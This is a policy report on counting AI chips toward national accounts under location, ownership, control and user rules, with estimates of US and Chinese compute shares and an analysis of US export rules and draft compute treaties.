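# Counting AI chips for countries when host, owner and user differ

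## What does it mean to count an AI chip for a country?

AI chips are processors for the enormous amount of arithmetic that AI models need. Developers use them to train models, run experiments, and answer users' requests with finished models (inference). The chips sit in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with a heavy electricity supply, cooling equipment and fast network links. This computing capacity, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so some researchers want governments to agree to limit it.

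Such an agreement needs a national account for every state that has joined, meaning the total of AI chips, or of computing time, that a counting rule assigns to that country. No treaty on compute is in force; so far there are only drafts and proposals. A chip that a Japanese company owns and uses in Osaka would be easy to assign, but many data centres have ties to several countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, some running and some only planned, and 537 of them involved a foreign government or company.

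### The layers of a data centre

A data centre's land and building may belong to one company, such as a property developer that leases out finished halls, and the chips inside to another. Hyperscalers, which are technology companies that run data centres on a very large scale, own most of the world's AI chips. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, by some definitions, Oracle. All except Meta have a cloud business, which rents computing capacity to other firms. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

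Whoever financed a chip may also have a stake in it. *AI Chip Owners*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives public estimates of who holds the world's AI hardware. It lists some chips under a technology company's name although outside investors own part of them, often through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold a particular asset). Other chips are collateral for loans, so a bank in yet another country may have a claim on them if the borrower defaults.

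The operator runs the data centre from day to day. Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre's operations or provided cloud services, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. The tenant rents computing time and chooses what to run. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A tenant can also rent capacity on to others, as Microsoft does when it takes capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers.

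The last party is the end user, the person or firm that sends requests to the tenant's model. OpenAI has around a billion end users, and in 2025 it used roughly half of its compute to serve them. A count by end user would therefore divide the chips in a single building among most of the world's countries, and the division would change every hour. People who talk about counting chips "by use" nearly always mean use by the tenant, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

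### Chips and chip-hours

A stock is a quantity at one moment, such as 10,000 chips on 1 January, while a flow is a quantity over a period. Computing time is a flow, and its natural unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour. Because owners hold chips and tenants buy chip-hours, comparing the two in a treaty requires converting one measure into the other.

Dividing chip-hours by the number of hours in the period gives the average number of chips. Ten thousand chips supply 87.6 million chip-hours in a year (10,000 × 8,760 hours), so a tenant who buys 52.6 million of those has had the use of 6,000 chips on average. A lab that rents 6,000 chips all year has the same annual average as a lab that rents all 10,000 for 219 days and none afterwards, but only the second could put 10,000 chips on one training run. If a cap (an agreed upper limit on a national account) is meant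 to prevent very large training runs, it has to use a short averaging period or limit the peak number of chips.

Chips also differ in speed, so a simple count of them would mislead. H100-equivalents (H100e) measure an AI chip's speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

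### Four bases for the count

There are four main answers to the question of whose chip it is.

- Location basis: a chip counts for the country in which it stands, installed in a data centre.
- Ownership basis: a chip counts for the country of the company that owns it.
- Control basis: a chip counts for the country whose companies or authorities can decide what it runs or switch it off.
- User basis: computing time counts for the country of the customer who uses it, wherever the chip stands.

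Counting by location, ownership or control gives a number of chips, while counting by user gives a number of chip-hours. Published figures do not always separate these bases. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the largest AI clusters, ranks countries by where the machines are located, but notes that location does not necessarily determine who uses them, because many are available through the cloud. *AI Chip Owners* instead credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them and does not include location.

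A related scheme comes from the debate about "compute sovereignty", governments' wish for AI hardware they can rely on. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, split the idea into three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors whose chips are in them. They argue that a country can be sovereign on one level and dependent on another, and that the level that matters depends on the government's goals. Their strictest combination of territory and ownership requires data centres on home soil run by domestically owned cloud companies. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet that standard, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

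Territory and company nationality correspond to the location and ownership bases. None of the four bases corresponds to the vendor level, which seems right for a treaty. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project for which they had information about the hardware. A vendor rule would therefore count most of the world's chips as American and reveal very little about who can train a model with them. Vendors still matter for control if they can disable a chip after selling it or withhold the next delivery.

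### The example hall

An imaginary data centre, the example hall, shows how the bases differ. It is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and holds 10,000 H100e. A Malaysian company owns the building. The Singapore subsidiary of a US cloud company owns and operates the chips. A Chinese AI lab rents 60% of the chip-hours, Malaysian firms rent the other 40%, and no chips sit idle.

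This set-up is plausible. Johor is the centre of what AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) calls the region's fastest-growing data-centre hub. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia drew RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese firms. The hall is small by current standards, at about 0.5% of the roughly 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI alone could use at the end of 2025.

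| Counting rule | Malaysia | Singapore | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ownership, by place of incorporation | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ownership, by ultimate parent | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Use (annual average) | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |

*National accounts for the example hall, in H100e.*

Ownership needs two rows because a company's nationality can be defined in more than one way. The subsidiary exists under Singapore law, but its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is American. US export rules go by where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The building's owner does not appear because none of the four bases depends on who owns the building or land.

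Control has no row because more than one party has some control over the hall. The US cloud company can lock out a customer or cut the power to the chips, and the US government may be able to order it to do so. Malaysian authorities can disconnect the electricity or send in the police. The Chinese lab decides what 6,000 of the chips compute for as long as its contract runs. Richardson and colleagues note that the host state, the operator's home state and the home state of users whose data the centre stores may all claim jurisdiction over one data centre. They argue that whether any of those claims amounts to real control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. A treaty that assigns chips to the country that controls them would therefore have to specify which power qualifies as control, for example the ability to switch the chips off against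 the wishes of everyone else involved.

US export law already uses three of the bases together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, which is a test of location. There is an exclusion for qualifying recipients whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, which is a test of ownership. The rule also has a test of use. Wherever the data centre is, exporters need a licence if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Chinese lab's share of the example hall is about 95 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold, so new chips for this hall would need a licence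 even if the recipient qualified for the American exclusion. These tests do not produce a national account. They only determine whether a given shipment may go ahead, so they can be combined without checking that the totals add up.

### Counted twice, or counted nowhere

In a treaty, the countries' chip counts have to add up to the total number of chips. They can fail to if a chip is counted for more than one country or for none.

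When states choose their own rules, chips can easily be counted twice or missed. If Malaysia declares all chips on its soil and the United States declares all chips that belong to American companies, the example hall appears in both declarations, and its 10,000 H100e are counted as 20,000. If Malaysia instead declares only the chips of Malaysian companies and the United States declares only the chips on American soil, neither declaration includes the hall, even though both are truthful.

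A shared rule reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it. Under the user basis, if a neocloud rents chips to Microsoft and Microsoft rents them on to a lab, both customers might report the same chip-hours. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a tally of large chip clusters, avoids this by listing chips under the owner or operator and not counting them again under tenants. Double counting can also occur when readers combine estimates made on different bases. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at about an eighth of the world's compute by adding up domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent through the cloud. That is a sensible estimate of the compute Chinese developers can access, but some of the same chips would also appear in a count of what American cloud companies own.

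Gaps in the count are less obvious. A count based strictly on where chips are installed misses those in a warehouse or on a ship. Chipmakers often deliver to server assemblers first, and it can take further weeks or months before a finished cluster runs. Chip-hours that nobody has rented have no user. Broken chips may or may not be repairable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, has special provisions for some of these cases. Parties would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and a defective or surplus chip would still count as a working one until an international body had arranged to certify its destruction.

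### Why a state under a cap cares

Suppose that Malaysia, Singapore, the United States and China have all accepted caps, and that each has room for another 8,000 H100e when the example hall opens. If chips are counted by location, Malaysia is 2,000 over its cap and has to refuse part of the hall, even though most of the computing is for a foreign lab. If they are counted by the owner's ultimate parent, the United States is 2,000 over, and Malaysia can host any number of such halls because none of them count toward its cap. If they are counted by user, 6,000 count toward China's cap and 4,000 toward Malaysia's, so the hall is allowed in full.

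Each state therefore has an interest in which counting rule is chosen, even before any number is settled. A country that hosts many foreign data centres would want to avoid the location basis. A country whose companies build data centres abroad, or whose labs rent chips there, would favour it because those chips would count towards another country's cap. The choice of rule can greatly change a country's count. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US share of the world's data-centre capacity rises from 54% to roughly 76% when foreign data centres with American operators are included.

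Loose treaty wording would postpone disputes over which country a chip counts for. The draft treaty on superintelligence makes each party responsible for clusters of more than 16 H100e "within their jurisdiction". Under international law, a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. Without further definition, the phrase could therefore cover the example hall twice, once for Malaysia and once for the United States.

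### Five tests for a counting rule

A good rule has to do more than settle whose chip it is on paper. Five tests cover most of what can go wrong.

1. Completeness: every chip that the agreement covers lands on some account. This is partly a question of wording and partly one of knowledge. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.1 million were in Chinese hands and 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners.

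2. No unintended double counting. The qualification is there because negotiators might enter a chip on two accounts on purpose, say to make both the host and the owner answerable for it. What they need to avoid is a total that exceeds the number of chips without anyone having decided that it should.

3. Verifiability: other parties can check an entry without having to trust the state that made it. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with some 10,000 H100e, so the example hall sits right at the edge of what is visible from orbit. A rental contract is not visible from orbit at any size. One proposal, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is a central registry in which owners or operators would record both who owns each chip and where it is, with an update at every sale. It would support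 the location and ownership bases, but it would have no entry for the tenant.

4. Resistance to relabelling: nobody can shift chips from one account to another by paperwork alone. The US cloud company could sell its Singapore subsidiary to a friendly Malaysian holding company and lease the chips back the same afternoon. The Chinese lab could rent through a Malaysian reseller. In both cases an account changes and the computing goes on as before. Moving 10,000 H100e to another country is slow and expensive by comparison, though a company that has yet to build can choose its country freely.

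5. Validity in a crisis: the account still describes who has the chips after the states involved have stopped cooperating. Most accounts look reasonable in peacetime. If Washington ordered the cloud company to drop its Chinese customer, China's 6,000 H100e could be gone within the day. The hardware would still be standing in Johor, on Malaysian soil, but Malaysia could count on it only if the owner had no way of locking the chips from abroad.

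## How much do national totals change with the counting rule?

The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute if chips are counted by location and at least 78% if they are counted by owner. China's share varies more in proportion, from just over 5% if only its openly acquired chips count to about 14% if smuggled and rented chips count too. Totals change most for countries that host data centres for others, as Malaysia does in the example hall.

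All of these figures are estimates by outside researchers, based on customs records, company accounts, electricity data and press reports. Because the datasets differ in date and coverage, some of the differences that appear to come from the counting rule come from the datasets instead.

### Location

The broadest estimate by location is Epoch AI's chip imports explorer, released in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including an estimate of the chips China makes itself. Epoch can trace chips through customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, which join processor and memory into a single part.

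*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the explorer, gives the US 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, so the US share is still rising. It gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, which is higher than China's share of compute because many of its chips are slow. China's share would therefore be nearly twice as large under a cap on the number of chips as under a cap in H100e. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is an extreme case. ChinaTalk converts about 1.5 million of them into only 224,000 H100e, but notes that the H20's large memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at serving finished models.

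Customs records are unreliable for smuggled chips because smugglers don't declare them honestly. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. Using Malaysian export records instead of Chinese import records would therefore move most of those servers from China's total to Malaysia's.

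Chips in transit also complicate national totals, because a count based strictly on location would miss them. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100e, so this stockpile equals more than half the AI computing capacity that Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025.

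Researchers can also list data centres one by one, but this covers much less of the total. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch's list of more than 60 very large sites, three of them in China, held about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used an older list of this kind for its often-repeated March 2025 shares of 75% for the US and 15% for China. Those shares are out of date, and the lower shares in newer figures don't show that both countries have lost ground, because the older figures describe a sample of large clusters and the newer ones describe chips in general. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's cluster data, treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

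### Ownership

The five US hyperscalers, counting Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips of its own design, and that Chinese companies held just over 5%.

Buyers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from the sellers' revenue. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share of that half. Microsoft, for example, accounted for roughly 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, and data-centre products made up 88% of that total, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was about 21%. Epoch converts such shares into chips, adds 3% to 6% because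 the largest buyers pay less per chip, and compares the result with each company's capital spending. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to Google and Amazon, and all of Huawei's to China.

The 71% leaves out some American owners, though it is often taken for the American share. CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000. Adding them brings the total to 78% of the world's 20.2 million H100e. Another 17% belongs to a mixed group that Epoch calls "Other", which includes some American neoclouds but also many buyers of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. The US share by ownership is therefore above 78%, though probably well below the 95% it would be if all non-Chinese owners were American.

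Epoch's 5% ownership share for China excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's share to about 9%. The world total stays the same because Nvidia sold these chips and they are already counted in the "Other" group.

Other estimates of smuggling are hard to compare with this one because they use different units. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, quotes a figure of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, which could mean many more H100e if a large part were recent models. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the roughly 945 H100e per megawatt that Epoch uses for a mix of recent Nvidia chips, that would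 be about 1.4 million H100e. This is close to the top of Epoch's range, although the gigawatt figure is from December 2026 and may include another year of deliveries.

### Why China has more chips by location than by ownership

China has about 10% of the world's compute by location but only 5% by ownership, even though few foreign companies run AI data centres there. Most of the gap seems to come from what each dataset includes. The 5% leaves out smuggled chips, which are in China and would add about 3 percentage points. Epoch's ownership data also cover only Huawei among Chinese chipmakers. ChinaTalk counts about 200,000 H100e from the others, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, which would add another point. Including both groups brings China's share by ownership to between 9% and 10%.

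The match is a bit too good to take at face value. The imports data run into 2026, the ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and customs records catch only some of the smuggling. Still, ChinaTalk gets a similar result by adding up the chips inside China by source: 460,000 H100e from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from domestic production. The total of 1.8 million is 9% of the world's stock. (This is only partly independent evidence, since ChinaTalk takes its figures for legal imports and Huawei from Epoch.)

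A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article also cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops, or quadrillions of operations per second, at the end of 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100e if the figure counts 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed. A treaty that relied on national declarations would first have to settle details such as bit length, since that choice alone doubles the total.

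The two rules can still produce real differences in national totals. A chip in Johor owned by a Chinese company counts toward China's total under the ownership rule and Malaysia's under the location rule, so more Chinese building abroad would narrow the gap or reverse it.

### Who operates the data centres outside the US

The study by Richardson and colleagues covers 775 projects and records the host country and, where known, the operator's nationality. The team used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, found them in 123, and reviewed the entries by hand. To identify operators, they started with a list of well-known companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Equinix, Huawei and Alibaba, then checked that the company was acting as the operator in each case. Equinix mainly leases space for other firms' servers, so an "operator" in this dataset does not always own the chips.

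Chip counts are unpublished for most projects, so Richardson and colleagues weighted each project by its reported investment, assuming that twice the money buys twice the compute. This is crude, as they acknowledge, because big buyers get discounts and construction costs vary by country. But counting projects without weights would be worse, because it would make a small government server room equal to a hyperscale campus. US companies operate 18% of the projects, but those projects account for 48% of the $360 billion total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US-operated share of investment is 56%.

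The main weakness of the 48% US share is that 36% of the value has no identified operator. The US share would be 84% if all of that value were American, and 75% if the unknown projects resembled the known ones. The 48% is probably too low for the projects in the dataset, but the dataset has limited coverage of China, and including more Chinese projects would lower the US share.

Excluding Chinese firms in China, the study could link only 11% of the value to a domestic operator. Many host countries would have a sizeable total under a count by location but a very small one under a count by the operator's nationality.

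Richardson and colleagues estimate a 76% American share by adding 48% of foreign capacity to the 54% located in the US. But the 54% describes data-centre capacity in general. For AI compute, it is better to start from Epoch's 72% and add 56%, the figure for AI projects, of the 18% of compute that is in neither the US nor China. The result is 82%, which fits the ownership data reasonably well. Its second digit means little, because the calculation mixes 2026 shipments with projects that the team collected up to the third quarter of 2024.

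### Use

No dataset gives national shares of use. The closest is the chip users explorer that Epoch AI launched in September 2026, which covers five American developers. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 30% of the world's stock. If every lab were at the top of its range, their share would be 44%.

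Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate for OpenAI on the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this into chips using the mix of models that Nvidia had been selling, then checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. The bill implies 1.64 million H100e, which agrees well with the first estimate. The estimate for Anthropic is shakier because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had.

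It can also be unclear who the user is. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, which may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's entire fleet. Epoch leaves this compute out but includes similar capacity at Anthropic's cloud partners, because Anthropic pays for that capacity. The choice doesn't affect national totals when the lab and the cloud company are both American, but it would if an American cloud company served a French lab's model.

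The other 70% of the world's compute runs advertising systems, smaller companies' models, Chinese labs' work and much else, and nobody has sorted it by the user's nationality. The US share by use must be well above 30%, but nobody knows by how much.

### How much compute China can reach

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million H100e, wherever the chips are, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes the 1.8 million inside China and about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The estimated total is 14% of the world's stock, with a range of 9% to 24%.

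A companion article in ChinaTalk also arrives at 2.8 million, starting from demand. It estimates that China's AI workloads need at least 558,000 H100e installed, then divides by 20%, the share of the total fleet it assumes is working at any moment. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, so the agreement between the two articles is weak support for either.

Rented compute is the most uncertain part. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The range is wide because the lower end is the sum of the deals that journalists and companies have reported, while the upper end is all the compute on the world's rental market. Chinese companies could be using that much only if no one else were renting any. To calculate the upper end, King starts with the 20 million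 H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and removes sales to China and to companies without a cloud business, which leaves 16 million. Removing what US frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the "Other" group lowers this to 9 million.

King thinks the figure is probably near 670,000, which would already add over 60% to what Chinese companies openly own. ChinaTalk's simulation gives 600,000 to 1.8 million. It starts from known overseas clusters, the largest in Johor, and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. This range seems more useful, though the allowance is guesswork.

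Cloud companies hold the records that would settle the matter. ChinaTalk asked the four major US providers what share of their compute serves companies with headquarters in China, and none would say. A know-your-customer rule, like the one the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, would make providers identify their customers. For national totals, they would also have to report each customer's ultimate parent and the chip-hours it bought, and resellers would have to do the same for their own customers. Neoclouds are probably the biggest gap in the data. ChinaTalk suggests requiring Nvidia to tell the US government who uses the chips it sells to non-American neoclouds in Southeast Asia.

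### The shares side by side

| Basis | United States | China | Date and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72% | about 10% | 2022 to 2026; customs records and Chinese production |
| Ownership | at least 78% | just over 5%; about 9% with smuggled chips | End of 2025; leading AI chips |
| Control (operator's home country) | roughly 82% | no sound estimate | Projects up to 2024, combined with 2026 location data |
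| Use | at least 30% | about 14% (range 9% to 24%) | End of 2025; five labs for the US, all reachable compute for China |

*Estimated shares of the world's AI compute. The rows do not share a date or method.*

China's ownership and use figures are comparable because both refer to the end of 2025 and to a world total of about 20 million H100e. On these figures, China's total would be more than two and a half times as large by use as by recorded ownership, or about one and a half times as large if the ownership count included smuggled chips. The American ownership and use figures aren't comparable, because the 30% use figure covers only five labs. Subtracting China's 14% from 100% doesn't give the American share either. ChinaTalk presumes that the US has some access to the rest, but European, Japanese and Gulf companies use part of it.

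The near match between the 72% of compute located in the US and the 71% that hyperscalers own is a coincidence. Some of the hyperscalers' chips are abroad, and many of the chips in the US belong to other companies.

A baseline from one December can be badly out of date by the next. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The estimates of Chinese renting also predate the US licensing rule of 19 November 2026. Any fall in China's share by use is likely to be slow, though, because the rule applies to new shipments and many existing contracts are long. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years.

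## Whose chips count under the quotas and draft treaties written so far?

The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export rule, is the closest any government has come to setting legal limits on each country's AI chips. The US Commerce Department published it in January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. In May, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies. The Diffusion Rule is still worth reading closely because it had to specify which chips would count against which country's quota.

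### Country quotas

The rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, the UK and Taiwan, could get chips with few obstacles. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. All other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, got a quota.

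The quota for 2025 to 2027 combined was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Every country in the group had the same quota, so India's was no larger than Malta's. A government that gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips could have its quota raised to as much as double. Once a country had used up its quota, US officials would refuse further applications.

The tally behind the quota covered much less than a country's whole stock of chips. The rule's text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), had officials add up the TPP they had licensed to each destination since the start of 2025, so earlier chips did not count. Chips that failed, got lost, moved elsewhere or changed hands would drop out of the total, although a resold chip would presumably be counted again under the licence its buyer needed.

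Small orders needed no licence, so on this wording they did not count towards the quota either. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Six unrelated companies could therefore have filled a hall of 10,000 H100s within a year without using any of the host's quota. The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so six subsidiaries of one group could not have done this.

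### Limits on companies

Large cloud companies could avoid the quotas by becoming "validated end users", which required them to meet American security standards and report regularly on where their chips were. The chips' owner had to apply, and if another company operated them, the operator needed its own authorisation.

Companies with headquarters in the favoured group could apply for universal status, which let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could put no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. A company's total included all the advanced chips that it, its subsidiaries and its parents owned.

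National status was also open to companies from the middle group, and it covered one country at a time. Each company's limit in that country rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (40,000 H100s) to 5,064 million in 2027 (320,000 H100s). Officials chose these figures to keep the clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. The text excludes these companies' chips from the country quotas, and several such companies could operate in the same country. A single approved company could therefore have held more than six times the quota of the country it was in.

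The percentage limits could be even more generous, because every chip a company installed at home increased the number it could install abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Seven percent of that is roughly 350,000 H100e, seven times Malaysia's quota. A neocloud with 50,000 H100e could have put only 3,500 in Malaysia.

The rule therefore counted chips mainly by location for the country quotas, and by both location and ownership for the company limits. Officials considered nationality as well as location because Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips. They also wanted American developers to be able to build large clusters abroad, which a quota based only on location would have prevented.

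### The example hall under the Diffusion Rule

The example hall's 10,000 H100e come to about 158 million TPP. How they would have counted depends on which authorisation the owner used.

| Owner's authorisation | Limit that the hall uses up | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Malaysia's quota | 20% |
| Universal status | The American group's limits for Malaysia (7%) and for all countries outside the favoured group (25%) | Depends on the group's size; it would need at least 143,000 H100e worldwide |
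| National status | The company's own limit in Malaysia | 25% in early 2025, 3% in 2027 |

*The example hall under the AI Diffusion Rule, if all its chips had arrived after the rule took effect.*

Malaysia's recorded total could therefore be either 10,000 H100e or zero with the same building, owner and tenants. The rule fails the completeness test when used for national accounting, which it was not designed for.

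The Chinese lab has no row, although it uses 60% of the hall. A validated owner could not have let the lab train the most advanced closed-weight models there (models whose developers keep the trained parameters private), but it could have rented the lab chips for inference. Either way, the lab's use would not have appeared in any country's total.

The licensing route also has a gap where location and nationality conflict. In AGORA's copy, one paragraph gives a presumption of approval to companies whose ultimate parent is in a favoured country, and the next applies the quota to shipments to any country outside that group. The example hall, with an American parent and a Malaysian address, fits both. The conflict would not have mattered while Malaysia had quota left. Once the quota ran out, one paragraph would have supported approval and the other denial, with no rule for which took precedence.

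The reverse case is just as unclear. If a Malaysian company had wanted chips for a data centre in France, the quota paragraph would have applied because the company is headquartered in Malaysia. But officials were to total the chips by destination, and France had no quota, so the chips would apparently have counted toward no country's quota.

### The 50% ratio for H200s

A second American limit is a ratio between two countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It allows case-by-case approval for exporting Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China. The earlier policy was a presumption of denial, which still applies to exports to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500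 gigabytes per second, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

Exporters must also show that the total TPP sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The comparison covers a single product, from its first US deliveries to the application date. Because both totals are for the same chip, counting TPP gives the same result as counting units, so at most one H200 can go to China and Macau for every two shipped to US customers for use in the country.

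If all of the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong left the United States under this rule, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million for domestic use.

A chip's location determines which side of the ratio it counts on, if any. An H200 that an American cloud company installs in Johor, Malaysia, counts on neither side. A Chinese company's H200 in Texas would add to the American side and so raise the number China could import. Chips in an American company's data centre in Shanghai would use up part of the Chinese allowance.

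The ratio leaves out most of what determines a country's computing power, including newer and faster American chips, chips that China makes itself, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also compares shipments, so a chip that American customers scrapped years ago still counts toward the export limit. A chip made only for the Chinese market would have a limit of zero, however slow it was, because it has no American sales. The wording leaves open whether an exporter should count only its own shipments or everyone's.

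One stated aim of the rule's conditions is to keep the destination's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The ratio does little to achieve this, because China's total could rise or fall for other reasons while the ratio stayed at 50%.

The rule deals with use by requiring applicants to list any intended cloud customers that are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. A Chinese lab using a data centre in Shanghai would be on the list, but a French firm renting the same chips from Paris would not. The list gives customers' names but not their chip-hours, so officials couldn't use it to work out each country's share of use. It also depends on what the data centre tells the exporter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes more generally that export controls depend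 on being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, but do not provide a way to check.

### What draft treaties limit

The main draft treaties limit AI training, so they don't have to divide chips among countries. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, the "cap" is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a threshold. This ban requires someone to be responsible for every training run, but it doesn't require national chip totals.

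*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the same approach in much more detail. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Clusters of more than 16 H100e would have to be kept in declared facilities and monitored.

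The articles set no national quotas. Sales of AI chips between parties are presumed to be approved, so a party could keep adding chips as long as inspectors could monitor them. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, could limit the world's annual chip production, but the draft has no formula for dividing up the chips produced.

Chips still need a responsible state, and the articles use several different phrases to identify it.

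| Subject of the provision | Words used | State responsible for the example hall |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | China for the lab; Malaysia for the site; probably the US and Singapore for the operator |
| Declared facilities | "within their jurisdiction" | Malaysia; arguably the US and Singapore |
| Challenge inspections | "in a given Party's territory" | Malaysia |
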